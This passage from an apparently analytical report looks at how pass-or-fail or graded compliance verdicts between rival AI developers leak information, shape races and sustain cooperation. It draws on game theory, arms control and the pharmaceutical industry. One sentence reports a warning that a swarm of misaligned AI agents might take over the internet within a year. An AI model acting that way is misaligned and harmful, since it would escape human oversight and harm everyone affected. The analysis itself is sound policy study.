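About two-thirds of the fails in the last row are false alarms, so a violator could blame the die, and B would often be wrong to reject that explanation. If the intermediary checked A every quarter and rolled again each time, an honest A would have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. An agreement that ended at the first fail would probably not last long, even if everyone complied.

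Repeated checks also undo the protection. If A's position doesn't change, B can rely on the majority of the reports, which has less than a 1% chance of being wrong after five checks.

The intermediary could avoid this by rolling once and repeating the same report until A's true status changes. A false alarm or a missed violation would then last until that change. Any switch between pass and fail would also prove to B that A's status had changed.

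B has to trust that the intermediary used a fair die. An enclave could help by making the random draw and certifying which program made it, without revealing the result.

Errors do less harm if they affect only developers close to the limit. The intermediary could add −0.01, 0 or +0.01, each with equal probability, to A's log-perplexity before comparing it with 0.70. A would always pass at 0.71 or above and always fail at 0.68 or below. The outcome would depend on chance only at 0.69 and 0.70, where the verdict would have a one-in-three probability of being wrong.

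This verdict leaks 0.765 bits under B's original beliefs, more than the 0.479 bits with the die, but an honest developer can avoid false alarms by leaving a margin of 0.01. The intermediary should draw only once for each model. If it drew again at every check, B might see the same model both pass and fail, and would then know that A was at either 0.69 or 0.70.

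## What can a rival do with what it learns?

A has to consider what B could do with what it learns from a verdict, and the number of bits leaked doesn't determine this. B could speed up or slow down its own work. It could copy an approach that now appears to work, or abandon one that has failed. It could also change a release date or leave the agreement.

B's reaction to a pass can depend on its own position. Suppose B has made the same promise as A and stopped exactly at the limit, with a model at 0.70. Before the verdict, B thinks there is a one-in-three chance that A is ahead. After a pass, that chance falls to zero, and B's expected lead over A rises from 0.015 to 0.035. If A improves by 0.02 every three months, B's expected lead rises from about two months to about five.

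B can then slow down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that serving customers, capability research and safety research all draw on the same chips, so a developer in less of a hurry can move chips from capability research to safety. A leader can't wait forever, though. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a scenario in which the longest possible delay is 12 months, the estimated time a rival would need to catch up.

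If B's best model is at 0.74 instead, the same pass may make B hurry. The chance that A is within 0.01 of B rises from 25% to 37.5%, while the chance that A is ahead by 0.05 or more falls from one in three to zero. B may have accepted second place and now see that it could come first.

| B's response | When an ahead B might choose it | When a behind B might choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up | A turns out to be close | Catching up looks possible |
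| Relax | A turns out to be far behind | Catching up looks hopeless |
| Copy a direction | A has found a cheaper method | A has reached a level that B thought impossible |
| Abandon a direction | A tried the same method and it failed | A tried the same method and it failed |
| Change a release date | A has nothing comparable, so B can take its time | A has nothing ready, so B can launch first |
| Leave the agreement | The promise is holding B back | A has broken its promise and is pulling away |

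Only abandoning a direction depends mainly on which methods the two developers use. The other responses depend at least partly on who is ahead.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the decision to hurry. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

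A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, a weak team can rarely overtake a strong one by cutting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by departing alone. With n teams, they find three different results depending on what the teams know:

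- **No information.** Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Every team chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.
- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risk.
- **Public information.** Every team knows every capability. The leader's safety level is Δ/e, up to 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team.

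Under public information, the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams. This is the highest level that the second team won't undercut. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team has to go just below s − Δ to win. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the second team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so it does better by undercutting whenever s is above Δ/e. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader's safety is only 0.3 and the chance of a disaster is 70%.

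With two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability µ | Enmity e | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Public information is usually the most dangerous because it makes strong teams careless. A strong team that knows only its own capability can be careful, since it will probably win anyway. A careless team then wins only if it is weak and all the others are weak too. But if the teams know one another's capabilities, even a strong leader cuts safety when the second team is close behind. As µ grows, a close second remains much more likely than all the teams being weak.

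The fourth row is an exception, because public information is safer than private when enmity is lower and µ is small. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information in these conditions and to guard it when capability or enmity is higher. They also warn that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which makes agreements harder to reach.

That warning matters here because the model has no agreements. Each team chooses its own safety level and nobody checks it. In the public condition, every team also knows every team's exact capability, which is far more than B learns from one pass. A and B therefore can't use the model to work out how dangerous their verdict would be, but it does give them a reason to care what the verdict is about. A verdict on the limit of 0.70 reveals something about c, and in the model, knowing c leads teams to cut safety. If the verdict is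 instead about whether A keeps its monitor running, it reveals something about s, which B could use to hold A to its precautions.

### When a small lead doesn't guarantee victory

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however narrow its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state i beats state j is

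exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)).

The number m sets how strongly a lead in performance affects who wins the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. In the limit, as m grows to infinity, the better performer always wins and the two models become the same.

In an example with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m, the decisiveness of the race, is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is above it. As m falls, luck plays a larger part in deciding the winner, so two evenly matched states gain less by cutting safety and quickly become more careful. States that can't see each other's capabilities adjust more slowly, because the typical winner among them has a comfortable lead and a slightly less decisive race hardly changes its chances.

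Disclosure therefore helps most when luck plays a large part in the race or when disclosure reveals a wide gap between the rivals. It does the most harm when the rivals are close and a small lead settles the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive early in research and more decisive near the end.

It isn't obvious which description fits AI developers. They sell competing products, and a company that launches second can still do well, which suggests a low m. But if Pachocki is right that small improvements in perplexity near the floor may bring large leaps in intelligence, a lead of a hundredth could become more decisive as models improve.

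A wide gap may not calm a very hostile rival either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the laggard is not very capable, or the two sides are only moderately adversarial, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A fail verdict that showed B how far behind it was could therefore make B give up or become desperate.

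Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with history. The United States underestimated Soviet progress on satellites until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower then gave new priority to a delayed American project, and the country launched its first satellite less than four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. Because its rivals didn't know how far behind they were, they didn't start a race. These cases fit the model, but a few chosen examples aren't enough to test it.

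### The missile gap

Uncertainty about a rival's progress can also start a race. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

The American overestimate of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s is a clearer case, because the actual numbers later became known. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force did privately estimate that the Soviet Union was well ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. But the United States responded by building its own as fast as it could. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

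Emery-Xu and colleagues think that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race if it had credibly shared its capabilities. A binary report could have done this without giving an exact count. If a trusted intermediary had confirmed that the Soviet Union had fewer than 50 intercontinental missiles, the Air Force could no longer have believed that there were hundreds. But the Soviet leadership would have had to admit to a weakness that it was bluffing to hide.

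The same could happen between A and B. If B is cutting safety to catch up because it fears that A is already at 0.66, a pass removes that fear. Here the leak itself does good, because it reassures B about A's capabilities. Some developers may be making a similar mistake today. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", so American developers who assume otherwise may be hurrying for no reason.

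Better information might not have stopped the missile race, though. The United States went from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it learned that its estimate was false. The estimate may have started programmes that were hard to stop, or the government may have wanted a large arsenal anyway.

### What drug companies do when a competitor fails

Drug companies often hear brief news about one another's projects. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied whether a company becomes more likely to stop developing a drug after a competitor gives up on one. There is no comparable record of how AI developers react to verdicts.

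The data cover 10,639 projects, each pairing one drug with one disease, that entered phase II clinical trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works in patients. Krieger recorded when each company announced that it was stopping a project. He then measured how often companies dropped related projects in the two quarters after such an announcement. He compared this with the rate for projects of the same age, aimed at the same disease, that had no recent news of that kind.

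The effect depended on what the two projects had in common:

| What the failed project shared with the other company's project | Change in the rate at which the other company stopped |
|---|---|
| Same disease and same biological mechanism | 109% higher |
| Different disease, same mechanism | 17% higher |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No significant change on average |

Companies dropped an average of 1.2% of projects per quarter, so an increase of 109% would raise a typical project's risk of being dropped to about 2.5%. Most companies continued their projects even after the most relevant news. Still, Krieger estimates that learning from competitors' failures redirected more than $2 billion of research spending.

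When Incyte announced in 2018 that its cancer drug epacodastat had failed, the effects on rivals were unusually visible. NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of a drug that blocked the same enzyme, citing a competitor's failure. Bristol-Myers stopped three trials of its own drug of this type, which it had obtained through a $1.25 billion acquisition.

A competitor's failure can also be good news because it leaves more of the market for everyone else. Krieger found that companies with few competitors were more likely to continue their own projects after a competitor's project with a different mechanism failed. Companies also seemed to ignore news about less advanced work. Those with projects in phase III, the next and larger stage of trials, did not respond significantly to phase II failures.

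The study can't rule out every other explanation. Two similar drugs might fail at about the same time for the same reason, without either company learning from the other. Krieger found no rise in terminations in the three quarters before the news, which makes it less likely that companies were already reacting to rumours. Several further checks gave similar results.

Applying the figures to B raises larger problems. Drug companies know which mechanism and disease a failed project involved, and often read why it failed. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (2024) likewise argues that companies are more likely to suspend projects when they see the details of their peers' failed trials. But if B hears only "fail", it does not know what A tried. Krieger's results suggest that news about an unknown method would affect B much less than news about its own method.

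A fail at 0.70 also means nearly the opposite of a failed drug trial. A has broken its promise, but its training has succeeded, so B has more reason to imitate A than to give up. Krieger measured only reactions to failure, but *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on imitation. It linked drug candidates to later drugs with similar molecules and found that novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire successful successors. But a drug company can study a competitor's molecule, while B would learn from a fail only that someone can build a model below 0.70.

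B would learn about A's methods only if the verdict came with a reason or covered a method by name. For example, if A had promised not to use a particular training technique and the verdict showed that A broke the promise, B would know that A thought the technique was worth the risk.

### Does a narrow verdict escape the arms-control dilemma?

If A fears these reactions enough, it may refuse to take part in any check. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that a similar fear is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

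In their model, one state may build up its arms and another may monitor it. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, which sets a minimum level of openness. But it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack, or to arm itself, than to keep the agreement, and this sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, the two states can't make an agreement that both will keep. If monitoring revealed nothing useful except compliance, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

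Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Shipyards took years to build battleships in the open, so spies could count them and no country had to admit inspectors. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain feared would reveal how far its stocks of war material had fallen.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors looking for banned weapons in Iraq needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security, while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and the US government took this as a sign of guilt. The 2003 war followed, although Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996.

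Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party whose report would amount to a compliance verdict. They write that in principle this "averts the trade-off altogether". In practice, either side may suspect the third party of bias or fear that its opponent will infiltrate it, as the CIA reportedly infiltrated UN inspection teams in Iraq.

Even a perfectly trustworthy third party would solve only part of the problem. A third party works well when the secret happens to be in the same place as the evidence. Nobody could have learned how to get past Saddam's guards from the verdict "Iraq has no banned weapons." American negotiators found a similar solution for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. A sensor at a Soviet factory would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

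A narrow verdict helps less when the secret is the very quantity that the agreement limits. According to an older explanation of Iraq's behaviour, Saddam wanted Iran to believe that he might still have banned weapons. If so, even a pass that revealed nothing else would have exposed him. Coe and Vaynman reject this account for lack of evidence, but A would be in a similar position whenever it wanted B to overestimate its models. Britain's problem was milder because a pass on a generous limit would have hidden how small its stocks were, but A and B don't have that option.

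Coe and Vaynman worry that the monitoring state will exploit what it learns by breaking the agreement. But B could also profit from a pass while keeping every promise, for example by bringing a launch forward. A therefore has to weigh the agreement's value to it against the harm from such legitimate reactions, as well as the risk that B will leave.

Whether B leaves may again depend on who is ahead. If B has stopped at 0.70 and a pass shows that A is no further ahead, B may conclude that only its promise is keeping it from extending its lead. If B is at 0.74, the limit doesn't restrict B yet and may be holding A back, so B has good reason to stay. *The IAEA Solution* studies a pact in which the side that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being first brings high rewards, the size of the gap between the two sides helps determine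 whether such a pact can prevent a race.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes a more basic objection to this line of research, which is that both sides must be seriously open to a deal before negotiators work out how to share proof of compliance safely. If a developer expects to win the race and sees little danger in winning, even a well-designed verdict won't persuade it to accept a limit.

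## Can a pass or fail alone keep rivals cooperating?

If a developer accepts a limit that no court will enforce, its main reason to keep complying is what its rivals will do if it stops. Economists study such promises with repeated games, models in which the same parties face the same choice many times and can react to the past. *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2024) lists three conditions for cooperation. The players have to care enough about the future, they have to be willing to carry out their threats, and they need information that depends on what they did, which is the only one of the three a verdict can supply.

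### A's choice each month

In the simplest version, developers A and B both hold back and the intermediary checks only A. One month of mutual restraint is worth 1 to A. If A breaks the limit while B still holds back, that month is worth 1 + g to A, where g is A's temptation. If the agreement breaks down, both race and every later month is worth 0. A values a payoff next month at δ times the same payoff this month, with δ between 0 and 1.

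At the end of each month, the intermediary reports a pass or a fail. If A has broken the limit, the report is a fail with probability q, the detection rate. If A has complied, the report is still a fail with probability p, the false-alarm rate. The first fail ends cooperation for good, a rule economists call a grim trigger.

1. Let V be the value to A of an agreement that it always keeps. A gets 1 this month, and with probability 1 − p the agreement survives and is worth V again next month. So V = 1 + δ(1 − p)V, which gives V = 1/(1 − δ(1 − p)).
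2. If A breaks the limit for one month and then complies again, it gets 1 + g + δ(1 − q)V.
3. A therefore does at least as well by complying if

g ≤ δ(q − p) / (1 − δ(1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the largest temptation that the agreement can deter. The condition is the same if A breaks the limit every month, so it also covers the case where A trains a forbidden model once and profits from it until the intermediary catches A.

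With δ = 0.9 and a perfect intermediary, the agreement deters A from cheating as long as the extra gain from one month of cheating is worth no more than nine months of restraint. If the intermediary catches 80% of violations and wrongly fails a compliant A 5% of the time, that limit drops to about 4.66 months. Even if A never cheats, cooperation will break down after 20 months on average.

If the intermediary also checks B, with the same error rates, and a fail by either developer ends the agreement, the agreement will last only about ten months on average. The largest temptation it can deter in A falls to 3.42.

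### False alarms and missed violations

The two kinds of error do different amounts of damage. All the figures below assume δ = 0.9.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Largest temptation deterred | Value of the agreement to a compliant A | Average life if A complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 9 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 80% | 0% | 7.2 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 100% | 5% | 5.90 | 6.90 | 20 months |
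| 80% | 5% | 4.66 | 6.90 | 20 months |
| 80% | 10% | 3.32 | 5.26 | 10 months |

A 5% false-alarm rate weakens deterrence more than missing one violation in five does. Both kinds of error reduce how much A can lower its chance of a fail by complying. False alarms also shorten the period of cooperation that A would lose by cheating, while missed violations do not harm A when it complies.

Greater patience can't make up for false alarms. If δ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the largest temptation a perfect intermediary can deter rises from 9 to 99. With the 80% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, it rises only from 4.66 to 12.5. Even if A valued every future month as much as the present one, the intermediary could not deter a temptation above (q − p)/p = 15.

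The intermediary may therefore do better by requiring strong evidence before it reports a fail. If a stricter standard lowered the detection rate from 80% to 60% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 1%, the bound would rise slightly, to 4.87, and the agreement would last 100 months on average.

### Deterring without revealing

The condition for compliance depends only on A's patience and on how much more often a violator fails than a developer that complies, so it is the same however good A's models are and whatever B believed about them beforehand.

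Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, presents a more general result that he obtained with Sugaya. In any equilibrium of any repeated game,

gain from deviating ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs).

Detectability measures how much the distribution of reports changes when a player deviates instead of complying. For a pass or fail, it equals (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), or about 11.8 with the rates q = 80% and p = 5%. The variance of payoffs matters because a report can deter a player only if the player's payoff depends on it.

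Deterrence and leakage can therefore come apart, as three reports on A illustrate:

- The intermediary checks whether A kept a monitor running, with the 80% and 5% rates. This deters temptations up to 4.66. If the monitor's operation has nothing to do with the strength of A's models, it leaks nothing about log-perplexity.
- It checks the limit of 0.70 with the same error rates. The bound is again 4.66, but under B's original beliefs the verdict leaks 0.45 bits about A's log-perplexity.
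- It reports only whether the last digit of A's log-perplexity is odd or even. As in the launch example, this leaks a full bit, but it deters nothing, because half the compliant values and half the forbidden ones are odd.

Even the second report may reveal nothing about A's models. If B knows that A's temptation is below 4.66, it can expect A to comply, so it will read a pass as routine and a fail as a false alarm. The check still deters A, because A would face an 80% chance of a fail if it cheated. In practice, B can't see A's temptation and will keep some doubt, so a check on a capability limit will usually reveal something.

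### A price war that nobody caused

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) explains why rivals such as B might temporarily end the agreement after a fail they know was a false alarm, even though doing so seems senseless.

In one model of a cartel, the member firms agree to produce less to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not what the others produce. The price falls when a firm overproduces, but also when demand is weak. So the firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competitive output for a fixed time, and then restrict output again.

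In this equilibrium, no firm ever cheats. Each firm knows the others have no reason to overproduce, so it can infer that a low price means weak demand. The firms start the price war anyway, because overproducing would become profitable if they ignored low prices. During the war, no firm can gain by being the only one to cut output.

Green and Porter give the example of a trade association that sends its members weekly prices. If the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and each price war lasts ten weeks, the industry will have about one war a year and spend a fifth of its time in price wars. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. In the model, the recurring price wars hold the cartel together, although an outsider might take them as a sign that it is failing.

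A and B could likewise race for a fixed time after each fail and then return to the limit. With δ = 0.9 and the 80% and 5% error rates, the length of the breakdown has these effects:

| Length of breakdown after a fail | Largest temptation deterred | Value of the agreement to a compliant A | Share of months spent cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.65 | 9.57 | 95% |
| 2 months | 1.18 | 9.21 | 91% |
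| 6 months | 2.61 | 8.26 | 77% |
| 12 months | 3.66 | 7.56 | 63% |
| Permanent | 4.66 | 6.90 | Falls towards zero |

If A's temptation is 1, a two-month breakdown is enough, and anything longer gives up cooperation unnecessarily. A permanent breakdown is worth threatening only if the temptation is large.

Wolitzky describes another way to soften the punishment, where the players use a shared random draw to decide whether a bad signal ends cooperation. With a temptation of 1, A and B would need to end the agreement after only 16% of fails. If A complied, the agreement would then last more than ten years on average, instead of 20 months.

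Neither method eliminates the losses from false alarms. With the random draw, A loses an average of g·p/(q − p) per month, or 6.7% of the value of restraint when g is 1. That loss doesn't shrink as A becomes more patient, because a more patient A is easier to deter but also loses more from each breakdown. Only improving the check or lowering the temptation reduces it.

A cartel can lower the temptation to cheat by restricting output less. Green and Porter note that the most profitable cartel gives up some profit in normal times to make price wars rarer and shorter. By the same logic, A and B might do best with a somewhat looser limit than they would choose if they could observe each other perfectly.

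Simple reports can be enough to keep rivals cooperating. In *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) prove that some of the best equilibria in which all the firms act alike use only two output levels. The firms need to know only whether the price falls within a certain range, so a yes-or-no report could be enough. The next section considers whether AI rivals could do better with finer reports.

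### Fines instead of breakdowns

Green and Porter's firms have to punish everyone because a market price doesn't show who overproduced. A verdict on A does identify A, which allows a less damaging punishment. Wolitzky shows that if there is a separate signal about each player, the players can use payments to cooperate without any loss. After a bad signal about one player, that player pays the other, and cooperation ends only if that player refuses.

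In our example, a fine of g/(q − p) is enough to deter A. For a temptation of 1, the fine is 1.33 months' worth of restraint, and a compliant A would pay about 0.07 a month on average because of false alarms. B would receive the money, so the two developers together would lose nothing. The largest temptation that fines can deter is still 4.66, because A would let the agreement end rather than pay more than it is worth.

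With fines, B would gain from every fail and might press the intermediary to be harsh. Fines also don't work with the pooled verdict on five developers, since nobody would know who should pay after a fail.

### A lead that outlasts the agreement

A cartel member that overproduces earns extra money for a few weeks, and then the price war wipes out its advantage. But an AI developer that has trained a forbidden model still has the model after failing a compliance check, so it enters the race ahead of its rivals.

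This effect doesn't appear in the simple game because breakdown there is worth 0 to everyone. Suppose instead that a forbidden model makes the race worth 3 to A. The largest temptation the agreement can deter then falls from 4.66 to about 2.5. If the race is worth 6.5 or more to A, the agreement can't deter any temptation. A and B could agree that a violator must delete the model, but A would keep what it had learned from training it.

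One undetected month of cheating might give A a decisive lead in the race, and that prize could be many times larger than any monthly gain. With the 80% and 5% rates, and no other gain from cheating, A will comply only if the prize is worth less than about 33 months of restraint.

Here, missed violations matter more than false alarms, which reverses the earlier ranking. Eliminating false alarms would raise the largest prize for which the agreement can deter cheating from 33 to 50, while raising the detection rate from 80% to 95% would raise it to 131. An intermediary that worries about ordinary commercial temptations should therefore be slow to report a fail, but one that fears a decisive breakout should report more quickly and accept more false alarms.

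Expecting rapid change also lowers δ. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since around the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its own successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. A developer that expects the world to change that much in a year has less reason to care about an agreement's second year. If δ fell to 0.5, even a perfect check could deter temptations only up to 1, and the imperfect one only up to 0.71.

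The parties can respond by changing what they promise so that cheating gains them less. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the most stable agreement between two racing states is the one in which defecting first adds the least to a state's chance of winning. An agreement is also more stable if it greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe, because a defector then has more to lose.

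Temporary punishment is harder for AI developers too. After a two-month race, A and B may both have models below 0.70, so they couldn't simply return to their old limit. They would have to negotiate a new one, and each breakdown would leave less room for restraint.

### Would B carry out the threat?

All of this assumes that breakdown hurts A and that B is willing to cause it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which the first assumption can fail. Two unsafe developers earn 2 points each per round, while two safe ones earn 1. Unsafe development becomes worse for both only because the risk of disaster builds up. Over the whole game, two safe players expect 59 points each, and two unsafe players each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. If both put the risk of disaster below about 13%, they would rather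 race, and the threat of a race wouldn't deter either.

If the risk is very high, the problem is B's willingness to race. *Agreements Have a Clock* analyses two countries that pause AI development for 36 months while each watches for a secret advance by the other. In the main example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and the other does not respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. A country that discovers the other's secret advance therefore prefers to race, even though racing raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 40%.

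With these payoffs, a 32% chance of detecting a breakout in time is enough to deter it. Deterrence is a weaker standard than security, because a country that tried a breakout anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times the most that either country would accept.

The leader's threat to race in response isn't credible if a race is too dangerous. The scenario the paper draws on has much higher risks, and racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would rather wait than respond, so no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. But by month 10.4, the agreement is no longer worth its monitoring costs.

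The agreement weakens over time because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme launched later advances faster. In the main example, a follower that broke out at the start would need 12 months to catch up, but only 5.74 months if it broke out two years later. The leader would then have less time to discover the breakout and respond, and a late verdict would shorten that time further. Deterrence is harder still when rivals are more evenly matched. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but remained six months behind, deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

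These dates depend on the chosen payoffs, and the paper concedes that it has no evidence to guide the values it gives to survival and strategic control. The conflict between the two requirements holds more generally. A race has to be bad enough to frighten A but not so bad that B would refuse to join it.

Even if both requirements hold, a verdict only makes cooperation possible. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the two countries could accept the monitoring and still both advance, because neither gains by pausing alone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar problem among profit-maximising firms. Its model has an equilibrium in which a firm that is behind always races, while the leader pauses once it is far enough ahead of safety research. But a racing equilibrium also exists, even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI development can. A and B therefore need a reason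 to expect restraint from each other before the first verdict.

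## What do graded reports add, and what do they give away?

When A passes at 0.70, B can't tell whether A's best model stands at 0.71 or 0.77, or, when A fails, whether A missed the limit by 0.01 or 0.04. A graded report can give B this information, which may help B respond sensibly but also reveals more of what A wants to hide.

### Grades, marks and scores

The intermediary can use ordered grades such as good, fair and poor, each covering a range of values. It can mark A separately on each commitment, so that A might pass on its limit and fail on its monitor. Or it can publish a score, which in our example would be the log-perplexity itself.

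If a measurement has twelve equally likely values, a pass or fail verdict leaks 0.918 bits, four equal grades of three values each leak log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the exact value leaks all 3.585 bits. Scores with more decimal places leak more, and one reported to the nearest thousandth would leak 6.9 bits.

Useful grades need a boundary at the limit, though, and the four equal grades lack one. One of them covers 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71, so it mixes a violation with two compliant values. B would usually learn more about A's models from these grades than from a pass or fail, but might still not know whether A had kept its promise.

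| Report on A's best model | Average leak in bits | Values B still thinks possible if A is at 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 0.918 | 8 |
| Pass, narrow fail (0.68 or 0.69), serious fail (0.66 or 0.67) | 1.252 | 8 |
| High pass (0.74 to 0.77), low pass (0.70 to 0.73), fail | 1.585 | 4 |
| Four equal grades | 2 | 3 |
| Exact value | 3.585 | 1 |

A compliant A reveals no more than it would under a plain pass-or-fail verdict if the intermediary grades only the fails, but it reveals more if the intermediary grades the passes.

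Separate marks also leak more than a single combined verdict. Suppose A has promised to respect the limit, keep a monitor running and protect its model weights, and B thinks A has a 90% chance of keeping each of the last two promises, regardless of A's log-perplexity. Separate marks then leak the usual 0.918 bits about A's log-perplexity, while a combined verdict, which A passes only by keeping all three promises, leaks 0.528 bits. But after a combined fail, B would put the chance that A had crossed the limit at 72%, and might end the agreement when the only failure was a broken monitor.

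How much the extra bits are worth to B depends on the decision it faces. In the earlier launch example, B only needed to know whether A had a model below 0.70, so the exact score would be worth the same $200 million as the verdict. Suppose instead that B has a model at 0.72, and launching it earns $300 million if A's best model is weaker but loses $900 million otherwise. A pass leaves eight values, three of them at 0.72 or below, so a launch would still lose $150 million on average. The verdict is then worth nothing to B, while four equal grades are worth $75 million and the exact score $125 million.

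### What B can do with a grade

With grades, B can match its response to the severity of the violation. It might demand that an A at 0.69 pause and that an A at 0.66 delete the model. Under a pass-or-fail verdict, an A that has accidentally slipped to 0.69 has little reason to stop there, because going on to 0.66 brings the same punishment.

Grades above the limit give warning before a fail, which could otherwise be the first sign of trouble. The lines at 0.74 and 0.72 that A and B considered earlier amount to a graded report, and they would give both companies time to negotiate before A reached 0.70.

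Grades can also keep an agreement from collapsing over a doubtful case. Suppose the intermediary's evidence of a violation can be strong or weak. If A cheats, the intermediary finds strong evidence 60% of the time and weak evidence 20% of the time. If A complies, the intermediary still finds strong evidence 1% of the time and weak evidence 4% of the time. A report that counts both kinds as a fail has the 80% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate of the previous section. With a temptation of 1 and a random draw to soften the punishment, A loses 6.7% of the value of restraint to false alarms. If B reacts only to strong evidence, the loss falls to 1.7%.

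The intermediary could achieve the same saving with a pass/fail verdict by reserving "fail" for strong evidence. A middle grade is useful only if someone responds to it differently, such as by ordering a second inspection. If that second inspection were always correct, the detection rate would stay at 80% while the false-alarm rate fell to 1%, and with δ = 0.9 the agreement could deter temptations up to 6.52 instead of 4.66. But the intermediary could carry out the second inspection itself and send B only the final verdict, which would give B the same deterrence while revealing less about A.

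### When a better signal can't hurt

A general result in economics favours more information. Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved that a better signal about the players' past conduct expands the set of payoffs they can sustain, without removing any. *Information in Repeated Games* (2005) introduces this result with the question of what would happen to Green and Porter's cartel if demand varied less, so that firms could judge one another's output more accurately from the price.

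"Better" here follows the statistician David Blackwell's exact definition. One signal is better than another if someone who sees only the first could produce the second from it, by merging some results or adding random errors. For example, B can turn an exact log-perplexity into a pass or fail by checking whether it is below 0.70. Intuitively, B can always react to a detailed report as it would have reacted to a simpler one, so the detail does no harm.

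A report that leaks more bits isn't always more informative in Blackwell's ordering. The four equal grades leak more than twice as many bits as a pass or fail, but B can't recover the verdict from the grade that covers 0.69 to 0.71. Kandori's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that these grades would sustain everything a pass or fail does. The theorem does apply to the reports in the table that divide the passes or the fails further, because B can still tell from each of them whether A complied.

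The theorem assumes that all players see the same signal, that the signal concerns their past actions, and that they use pure strategies, meaning they don't choose their actions at random.

### When rivals cooperate better in the dark

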